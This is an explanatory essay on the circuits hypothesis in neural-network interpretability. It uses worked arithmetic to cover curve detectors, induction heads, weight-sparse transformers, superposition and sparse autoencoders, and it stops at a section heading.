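# The circuits hypothesis: are neural networks made of understandable features and circuits?

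## What the hypothesis claims

A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers. Its designers choose a layout and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of these numbers until the program does well at some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Training does not produce an explanation of how the program works. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to find one by studying the numbers.

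The circuits hypothesis is that the inside of a neural network consists of recognisable properties of the input, joined by connections a person can follow. People still argue about the version in *Zoom In*, an essay that Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues at OpenAI published in the online journal Distill in March 2020.

### Neurons, weights and directions

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each one receives the activations of the layer before. It multiplies each incoming activation by a number called the connection's weight, then adds up the products. In the image networks that Olah's group studied, a function called ReLU then turns any negative total into zero. Activations in these networks are therefore never negative, so a neuron excites a later one if the weight between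 them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from input to input.

A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, for instance 0.6 times the first neuron plus 0.8 times the second. It is called a direction because the activations of a layer with a hundred neurons can be treated as a point in a hundred-dimensional space, and the weights define a direction in that space. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of one on that neuron and zero on all the others.

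### The three claims

Olah and colleagues claimed that "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks," that features correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. A feature is a single number that depends on the input. It is meaningful if it genuinely responds to a property that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear, though the response may be noisy. A feature can be understandable without being obvious, and some neurons puzzled the group at first. They wrote of directions as well as neurons because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. They attributed this to superposition, in which a network stores extra features in overlapping directions.

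The claim about circuits is that features are "connected by weights, forming circuits", and that people can understand these circuits too. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them in the original network. Only features in adjacent layers are linked. Most circuits in the essay have fewer than a dozen features, but the definition sets no limit.

Universality is the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". "Zoom In" describes its own evidence for this as anecdotal. A couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, had turned up in several image networks. The paper also sets a demanding standard for better evidence, which is to find the same features in two networks and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlation between the networks is not enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector are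 different features, yet their activations will rise and fall together over most photographs.

They thought that if universality failed, the programme would not collapse but would become a different one. If universality held, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and carry it from one network to the next. Otherwise, they would have to pick a few important models and hope these stopped changing every year. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), a study of networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), argues that if small networks can learn completely different circuits for the same task, a large language model may contain many separate circuits for one task at once, and finding them could be combinatorially hard. Earlier work on modular addition had seemed to find such unrelated circuits, but the 2025 results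 made universality plausible again. Whether universality holds also depends on how similar circuits must be to count as "analogous". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish networks that arrive at the same algorithm from networks that also encode it in the same way, and find better support for shared algorithms.

Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists kept Schwann's first two claims, that the cell is the unit of structure in living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. His third, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, was wrong. Olah and colleagues concluded that a bold statement is worth making even if part of it fails. They also meant the claims partly as advice, since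 they thought this was a useful way to look at a network whether or not the claims turned out to be true. They acknowledged that others had already proposed versions of the feature and universality claims.

### A small circuit in numbers

In an invented example, one early neuron responds to wheels and another to fur, and both feed a later neuron that responds to cars. The weight from the wheel neuron to the car neuron is +1.5, and the weight from the fur neuron to the car neuron is −2.

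A photograph of a parked car gives the wheel neuron an activation of 2 and the fur neuron 0. The total at the car neuron is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × (−2) = 3, so its activation is 3. If a dog is lying in front of the car, the wheel neuron stays at 2 but the fur neuron rises to 2, so the total is 3 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. These three features and two weights make a circuit, and a person can state its algorithm, which is to count wheels as evidence for a car and fur as evidence against one.

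The same arithmetic works when the features are directions. Write n₁ for the earlier direction and n₂ for the later one, each as a row with one number per neuron. Write W for the table of weights between the two layers, with a row for each earlier neuron and a column for each later one. The weight between the two features is then

n₁Wn₂ᵀ

where the ᵀ (for "transposed") stands the row n₂ on end so that the multiplication goes through. Suppose each layer has two neurons, with n₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and n₂ = (0.8, 0.6). The first early neuron has weights of +2 and −1 to the two later neurons, and the second has +1 and +2. Then n₁W = (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2) = (2, 1), and multiplying by n₂ gives 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. One more unit of the earlier feature adds 2.2 to the later one, before ReLU. One of the four raw weights is negative, yet the connection between the features is clearly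 an excitation. Anyone who read the table neuron by neuron would have come away with a muddier story.

In a real image network, each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position of the two neurons in the picture. A circuit can therefore depend on where features appear as well as which features are present. For example, it can respond to wheels at the bottom of the scene and windows at the top.

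Later researchers use "circuit" and "feature" more loosely. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as any parts of the network's computation that together contribute to some behaviour, and its nodes can be features or whole components. In their survey, a feature can be a straight direction or a curved surface in the space of activations, provided that changing it changes what the network does.

### The dispute over meaningful neurons

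The claim about features was contentious in 2020. The introductory page of Distill's Circuits thread, the series of short articles that began with *Zoom In*, describes the original story of deep learning, in which each layer builds more abstract features out of those in the layer before. Many researchers still believed this story, and some thought the existence of meaningful neurons was almost trivial. Published examples included the object detectors that Zhou and colleagues had found in scene-recognition networks in 2014.

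Others were deeply sceptical. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely more on texture than on shape. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks exploit patterns that predict the right label but make no sense to people. On the sceptics' view, a neuron that seemed to detect dogs might really respond to a patch of fur, and the neurons people could interpret might matter less than those they couldn't. Olah and colleagues noted that many of these papers were more nuanced than their reputation, and that both sides lacked words to distinguish an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

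On ordinary photographs those two kinds of detector behave almost identically, so a list of the images that excite a neuron won't show which kind it is. The neuron's weights can help, so the claim about circuits bears on the claim about features. A true dog-head detector should draw on eyes, snout and fur in sensible relative positions, whereas a texture detector would not depend on their arrangement. Olah and colleagues said that thousands of hours with individual neurons had convinced them that understandable ones are typical. This was one group's experience, mostly with one image network, and a sceptic in 2020 had no strong reason to accept the claim without the detailed studies that the group promised in the thread.

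### A weak reading and a strong one

The weak version of the hypothesis is that some parts of neural networks are circuits that people can understand, and the strong version is that most of what a network computes can be understood this way. *Zoom In* contains both. It makes the strong claim that networks "consist of meaningful, understandable features", but the circuits it examines are "tiny subgraphs". It suggests that with enough effort, statements about a whole model might be broken down into statements about circuits, but presents this only as a hope.

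Their test for a single circuit is a good one. If you understand a circuit, you should be able to predict what will change when you edit its weights. In the invented example, setting the weight from fur to cars to zero should return the car neuron to 3 on the photograph with the dog and change nothing on photographs without fur. A wrong prediction means the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Enough correct predictions on one circuit in a real network establish the weak reading, which is only that some such circuits exist. Only a long record of failure would count against it, in which proposed features kept turning out to respond to something else and edits kept having effects that weren't predicted.

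The strong reading is much harder to confirm, because successful examples can't establish it, however many there are, and researchers publish the circuits they managed to understand. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar point about features in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He argues that there is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions, but that this is little reason to think they represent everything that way. Showing that explanations cover the network as a whole would support the strong reading. Leo Gao, who defends the goal of full understanding in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, proposes two kinds of measurement. One replaces a network's real activations with activations simulated from the written explanations of its features, and checks whether the network still performs. The other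 checks whether a proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it should explain. According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these measures, so researchers use weaker ones.

Several kinds of finding would count against the strong reading. The most direct would be a clearly useful mechanism that does not break down into directions. Smith gives the example of a chess program that always moves its knights legally even though no feature in it represents the rule, because the knowledge is spread over many heuristics. A subtler case is a direction that works like a loop counter in a program. It has a definite job but corresponds to nothing in the input, so a researcher who looks only at which inputs activate it may never work out its purpose. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title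 than "could be wrong".

Human limits might also prevent us from understanding networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a network's computation but that humans could not understand, however they were translated. They conjecture that such concepts are rare or unimportant, but offer no argument that this is true. Even the weaker form of their conjecture, that people can understand most of the important behaviour, is close to the strong reading of the circuits hypothesis. A commenter on Gao's post objected more simply that the world is very detailed, and that AI systems take on more of this detail than any person can keep in mind.

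Researchers often judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces what the full network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that an explanation can match the network's outputs through different steps. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same behaviour. On either reading of the hypothesis, then, matching outputs cannot show that a circuit is the only correct account. Predicting what happens when weights are edited or activations are altered inside the network is a harder test of an explanation, so success at it should count for more.

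### From image networks to transformers

The Distill thread aimed to study every neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, one at a time. By December 2021 Olah was at the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues there took the thread as their precedent and began the same kind of work on language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

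Nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its weights separately determine which tokens it copies from and what it copies. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer contains the neurons and processes each token on its own. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Elhage and colleagues had made little progress in understanding MLP layers, and mostly studied toy models with only attention heads and at most two layers.

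The definition of a circuit carries over with one adjustment. Individual entries of the residual stream have no special role, because rotating the whole space and the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A feature there can therefore lie along any direction. Since all layers share the stream, a layer can feed any later one. Multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which take the place of W in n₁Wn₂ᵀ.

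## Evidence from reading the weights: curve detectors and induction heads

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The Distill group's main example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues considered them a useful test because they fall between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts, and detectors for things like ears or cars, which many researchers doubt.

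The group gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four rest on how the neurons respond to images. When a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to excite one of the neurons, it produces curves. The ImageNet photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves in its preferred orientation, and those that excite it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted ones. The neuron responds to artificial drawings of curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When someone rotates a photograph, the neuron's activation gradually falls while that of the neuron for the next orientation rises. The images made from noise best address the worry that the neurons respond to something merely correlated with curves, since everything in those images is there because it raised the activation.

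The other three arguments use the weights. The connections from earlier neurons to the curve detectors form a recognisable method for finding curves. The later neurons that take input from curve detectors respond to shapes such as circles and spirals. And a person can set weights by hand that detect curves much as the learned ones do.

This evidence doesn't rule out that a curve neuron also responds to something else on rare occasions, as Olah and colleagues acknowledged. Weak activations are also harder to interpret than strong ones. One member of the group sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated a particular curve neuron. The group estimated that curves and imperfect curves accounted for only about 55% of the neuron's average activation, though many of the other images contained faint curves that the labeller had missed.

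### How the weights build a curve detector

The curve neurons get their input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. For example, a five-by-five grid of weights connects a neuron that detects an arch to an earlier neuron that detects a smaller arch the same way up. The large positive weights in the grid form an arch, with zeros and small negative weights around them. The later neuron therefore becomes active when the earlier one detects short arcs all along the path of a longer arc.

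If the earlier detector is tilted slightly, the positive weights are stronger on the side of the arch that it lines up with better. If the earlier detector responds to the opposite curve, a bowl, the weights along the arch are negative, so a bowl suppresses the arch neuron. The next neuron in the family responds most to a slightly rotated arch, and its pattern of weights is rotated too. Because of this symmetry, one explanation covers all ten neurons.

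The published weights are slightly simplified. Information passes through a narrow intermediate step between these layers, and the group multiplied together the weights into and out of that step, which ignores one ReLU.

To check their explanation of how the original network detects curves, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built an artificial network that works the same way. According to Olah's slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Cammarata and colleagues then showed drawings of curves to both networks, and the artificial neurons responded roughly as the original ones did across a range of radii and orientations. Unlike the original, the artificial network did not cope with changes of colour and texture.

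The working detector is much better evidence than a plausible story about the weights, because a wrong or vague story would probably not have produced one. It shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses nothing else. The group reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and they didn't know why the neurons respond a little to short lines at right angles to the curve.

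The original list of curve detectors was incomplete. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, a method for finding features spread over several neurons, to the same early layers. Gorton found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the orientations of the known ones. This supports the idea that curve detectors form an orderly family, but it also means that looking only at single neurons misses some of its members.

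### The same circuit in other networks, and perhaps in mice

Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet. They did not show that the same pattern of weights builds the detectors in those networks, so the finding did not meet their own standard for universality.

High-low frequency detectors, a less intuitive family of neurons, came closer to meeting that standard. *Zoom In* had described them as responding to fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurry area on the other, such as a hummingbird's sharp feathers against an out-of-focus background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) identifies fifteen of these neurons in InceptionV1 and traces how the network builds them. The earlier neurons with the strongest weights to the detectors fall into two groups, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. Each detector receives positive weights from the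 fine group on one side and negative weights on the other, with the signs reversed for the coarse group. Later neurons use the detectors mainly as one clue to where an object ends.

Similar detectors exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also breaks down the weights behind them in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the ResNet, and finds in each network one fine and one coarse component, arranged almost as mirror images. The circuit therefore recurs along with the feature. But it is a simple circuit, and all these networks learned to classify photographs. Olah's slides mention that networks trained to play Atari games mostly don't seem to learn meaningful features like these, which suggests that universality depends a good deal on the task or the data.

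Some neuroscientists had told Olah's group that high-low frequency detectors might also exist in brains. *Zoom In* said a successful prediction of this sort could be "extremely strong evidence for the universality hypothesis". Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported something similar in mice. They recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing, while awake mice looked at 5,100 photographs. They trained an artificial network to predict the responses, then used it to design twenty very different images for each neuron that should all excite it strongly. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded at about 75% of the level produced by their single best image, compared with the 85% the network had predicted.

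For many neurons, the images had two parts. The neuron responded to almost any patch of a preferred texture in one part of its field of view, but needed a particular fixed pattern in the other. The texture side tended to contain finer detail. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons help find object boundaries, which is also the main use of the detectors in InceptionV1. In an earlier version of the work, they pointed out that similar patterns strongly excite some units in artificial networks.

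The prediction therefore largely came true, but the match is not exact. On their smooth side, the artificial detectors respond to coarse patterns in general, whereas the mouse neurons respond to a specific one. The match is also only between features. To show that the circuits match too, someone would have to find that fine-texture and coarse-texture neurons in the mouse connect to these cells in the same arrangement as in the artificial network.

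### Induction heads

Language models contain a circuit that people can follow just as closely. Elhage and colleagues found it in their two-layer toy models. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, and A appears again, the circuit makes B more likely to come next. Researchers write this as [A][B] … [A] → [B].

Suppose the text so far is "Mr Pym sneezed because Mr", and each word is one token. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information from each token to the next, so the residual stream at "Pym" then encodes both "Pym" and the fact that the previous token was "Mr".

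The head in the later layer is called the induction head. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it could copy from. It copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query. At the final "Mr", the induction head's query represents "Mr", and each token's key represents the preceding token. The best match is the key for "Pym", the only token so far that follows a "Mr". The head copies "Pym" to the current position, which makes the model more likely to predict "Pym" next.

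The circuit works for almost any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it isn't a stored table of common phrases. A standard transformer with one layer can't have induction heads, because a single head can compare the current token only with the contents of earlier tokens, and no previous layer has added information about which token came before each of them.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked how much in-context learning this circuit accounts for. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions without changing its weights. They measured it as the difference in loss, a penalty for poor predictions, between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they switched off individual attention heads.

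In small models with only attention heads, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The evidence for this is causal, because in-context learning fell sharply when Olsson and colleagues ablated those heads. Researchers had also worked out the mechanism from the weights of such models, so the case is convincing. In small models with MLP layers, ablating induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads were responsible for most of it.

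"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also tests a modified architecture in which each head can blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, so a single head can perform induction. With this change, one-layer models, which had barely learned from context before, learned to do so, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training. The experiment shows that induction is enough to produce a large gain in learning from context, but a big model could still have other mechanisms.

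For large models, the evidence in 2022 was mostly correlational. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the in-context learning score jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) and stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same window. But many other things could have changed then, and the group had no ablations for its largest models. It also identified induction heads in these models by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, rather than from their weights, which would have been much harder.

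Some of these heads did more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the other language whose translation should come next. A looser version of the same circuit could do this, with tokens of similar meaning in place of A and B. Olsson's group presented the example as suggestive evidence, not proof, that induction heads explain a great deal.

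### A rival explanation of in-context learning

In-context learning can also mean few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. A prompt might list several English words with their French translations and then give one more English word for the model to translate. Other researchers had proposed that few-shot learning depends on function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. If you add this output to the model's computation on a prompt without useful examples, the model can often still perform the task.

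In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers and then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head scored. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both this score and the induction score.

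Yin and Steinhardt then ablated each kind of head and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Ablating induction heads lowered accuracy somewhat, but part of the drop came from heads that did both jobs, since heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other. When they left the top function-vector heads in place, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters hurt accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still hurt it badly.

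Few-shot accuracy and Olsson's measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, reflect different abilities, so this result does not overturn the earlier one. In the models above 345 million parameters, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads on Olsson's measure, although the gap shrank as models grew. The broad hypothesis that induction heads drive most in-context learning in large models now looks wrong for few-shot tasks, but the circuit itself is as well established as before.

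The two mechanisms may also be related. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads early on, but no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that models first learn induction, which is simpler, and then develop the more effective function-vector heads from it, though some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which complete abstract patterns rather than literal sequences, and argues that their outputs can be treated as function vectors.

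Yin and Steinhardt argue that their results challenge strong versions of universality. In their smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but in larger models function-vector heads had a much larger effect. A circuit that exists in every model may therefore matter much more in some models than in others, and a researcher who studies it only in a small model could misjudge its importance in larger ones.

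### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Weights are hard to read mostly because there are so many of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models to have few connections from the start. They used a layout close to that of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained the models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. The sparsest models ended up with about one weight in a thousand.

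They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it, fixing every part outside the set at its average activation so that it carried no information about the particular input. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar overall loss.

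One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 weights. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

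Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient and necessary for the task. To test sufficiency, they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, and the model still did the task. To test necessity, they replaced only the circuit's parts, and performance dropped severely. They caution that replacing parts with averages is not a perfect test of faithfulness.

Another circuit allowed a more demanding test. It determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, and it estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. For the same number of open brackets, a longer list gives a lower average. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The group predicted that the model would close a long nested list with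 only one bracket, a mistake nobody had seen before, and the test confirmed it. Long nested lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability, so those models may count brackets in a similar way.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models ease this trade-off, but the group had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The group does not expect to train a frontier model this way. It has begun to link sparse models to ordinary ones, so that changing a feature in the sparse model produces a matching change in the ordinary one. In one early trial, switching the quotation-mark signal this way made an ordinary model much more likely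 to choose the other mark.

### The limits of these cases

These circuits are good evidence for the weak reading of the hypothesis, but they are a poor sample for judging the strong one. Researchers picked curve detectors partly because curves are easy to define and draw. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Even so, some parts of the sparse models did several jobs, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. These models were also trained to be readable, so they can't show how readable ordinary networks are.

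The work is also slow. The Distill group expected to spend a week on the ten curve neurons but spent months. By the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. He also wrote in his slides that no human understood any non-trivial neural network. The three sparse circuits took only about one researcher-day each, but each covers one narrow task in a small model.

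The small weights left out of a circuit diagram are the hardest gap to assess. A weight of 0.01 hardly matters alone, but a thousand of them with effects in the same direction can matter more than the few large connections in the diagram. The hand-built curve detectors suggest that small weights matter little when the input is a clean drawing of a curve. For photographs, which are messier, the small weights could be noise, corrections for unusual cases, or parts of other features that share the same neurons.

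## Evidence on superposition: do features have neurons of their own?

A weight is easiest to interpret when the neurons at both ends each represent a single feature. If features share neurons, one weight can belong to several circuits, and we can learn little about any of them from its size and sign. Researchers long assumed that this sharing was common, but in October 2026 one of the people who first described it argued that it mostly doesn't happen.

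### Two problems in InceptionV1

In 2020, Olah and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When a program adjusted images to excite this neuron, the images showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron was not detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share.

A neuron with several meanings makes circuits hard to read because each weight is only one number. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them links every earlier meaning to every later one, which makes 25 connections. Perhaps only two of these are useful to the network and the other 23 are side effects, but all 25 share the same weight, so it doesn't show which two matter.

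The other problem came from a circuit for cars. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than having a neuron of its own. The group called this superposition. Since the network already had a clean car neuron, they thought that mixing the feature with others must have some benefit, and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can detect which of them is present from the overall pattern.

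Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Superposition requires more features than dimensions, but neurons can look polysemantic with just two features and two neurons. If one feature raises both neurons' activations and the other raises the first but lowers the second, both neurons respond to both features. A simple rotation still separates the features perfectly.

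### A toy model of superposition

To see whether superposition could work at all, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks so small that they knew every feature in advance. The input x is a list of numbers, one for each feature, with zero for any feature that is absent. A table of weights W compresses x into a shorter list, and the same table turned on its side, Wᵀ, expands it again. The output is

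ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where b is a learned constant for each feature. Training adjusts W and b to make the output as close as possible to x. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature.

Suppose there are three features but only two dimensions. Each feature's direction has length 1 and points 120 degrees away from the other two, and b is 0. The table WᵀW then has 1 along its diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else, because two directions 120 degrees apart have a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, x is (1, 0, 0) and WᵀWx is (1, −0.5, −0.5). ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), so the network recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are active, WᵀWx is (0.5, 0.5, −1) and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so each feature comes back at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the output is zero.

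Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on the features' sparsity, or how rarely they are active. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, the average squared error is about 0.004 for the triangle and 0.05 for dropping a feature. If each is active half the time, they interfere so often that the triangle is slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5.

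Trained toy models followed the same logic. Models with two dimensions were given five features of decreasing importance. When all five features were always active, the models stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, with the directions forming a pentagon. In other experiments, the switch into superposition was abrupt, and networks could do some simple computations on features stored this way.

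Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Their results show that superposition is a good strategy when features are sparse and outnumber the available dimensions, but not that InceptionV1 or any language model uses it. The compressed layer in the formula also has no ReLU, which makes it more like a transformer's residual stream than a layer of neurons.

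### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers need to find their directions before they can trace circuits between them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find these directions. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. It then multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total feature activation, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features for each input.

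In 2023, a team at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and examined 4,096 of them. A person rated how well an explanation fitted each neuron or feature, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. Gorton found that sparse autoencoders could also split some polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 into features with clearer meanings.

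A year later, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to claim that it was the bridge. This is better evidence than a high rating, which only covers when the feature is active, because it shows that the feature's direction also affects what the model does.

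Still, a direction that steers a model doesn't necessarily have a single meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered language models towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered well towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. These vectors show that a model's response to a direction can change completely with the direction's strength, unlike in the invented car example, where twice the feature has twice the effect. But Hewitt trained them to have such effects, so they aren't evidence that ordinary features behave this way.

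A more damaging objection is that the ratings may not show what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In a paper revised in January 2026, they report that in many settings these autoencoders scored about as well as ones for trained models, both at rebuilding activations and on automated tests of how well a written explanation predicts a feature. Text has structure of its own, and even an untrained network can respond differently to the word "bridge" than to other words. A readable feature may therefore come from the text and play no part in any circuit. The objection is weaker against the Golden Gate experiment, since a random network has no sensible behavior to steer.

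Sparse autoencoders also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when its residual stream at one layer is replaced with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction. The model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. To study a circuit, researchers need autoencoders at several layers, which could lose even more information. A circuit among the recovered features may therefore describe a noticeably less capable model than the original.

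### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that much of this effort was unnecessary. Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, co-authored *Zoom In* and found the car circuit with Olah in 2019. He now thinks they misread it, because if the network stored the car feature across dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read it back out, but "nothing reads that combination". He considers the connections ordinary generalisation, and adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published one.

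This is a strong objection to the original example, because the 2020 essay showed the car feature going into the dog neurons but not coming out. It doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Cammarata reportedly now believes that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they have in common. That contradicts what the group said in 2020, and the explanation would also have to account for the cat legs. Someone could test it by showing the network V shapes that look like neither animals nor vehicles.

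Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He made architectural changes that tend to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things as superposition would predict. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't force a network to mix unrelated features. But it comes from a single kind of image classifier, and language models could behave differently.

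He explains most of the remaining mixtures by a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related things too. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the final neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, since neurons in modern language models can have both. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and tools, so they aren't directly comparable. Cammarata acknowledges that the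 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

### Three tests in language models

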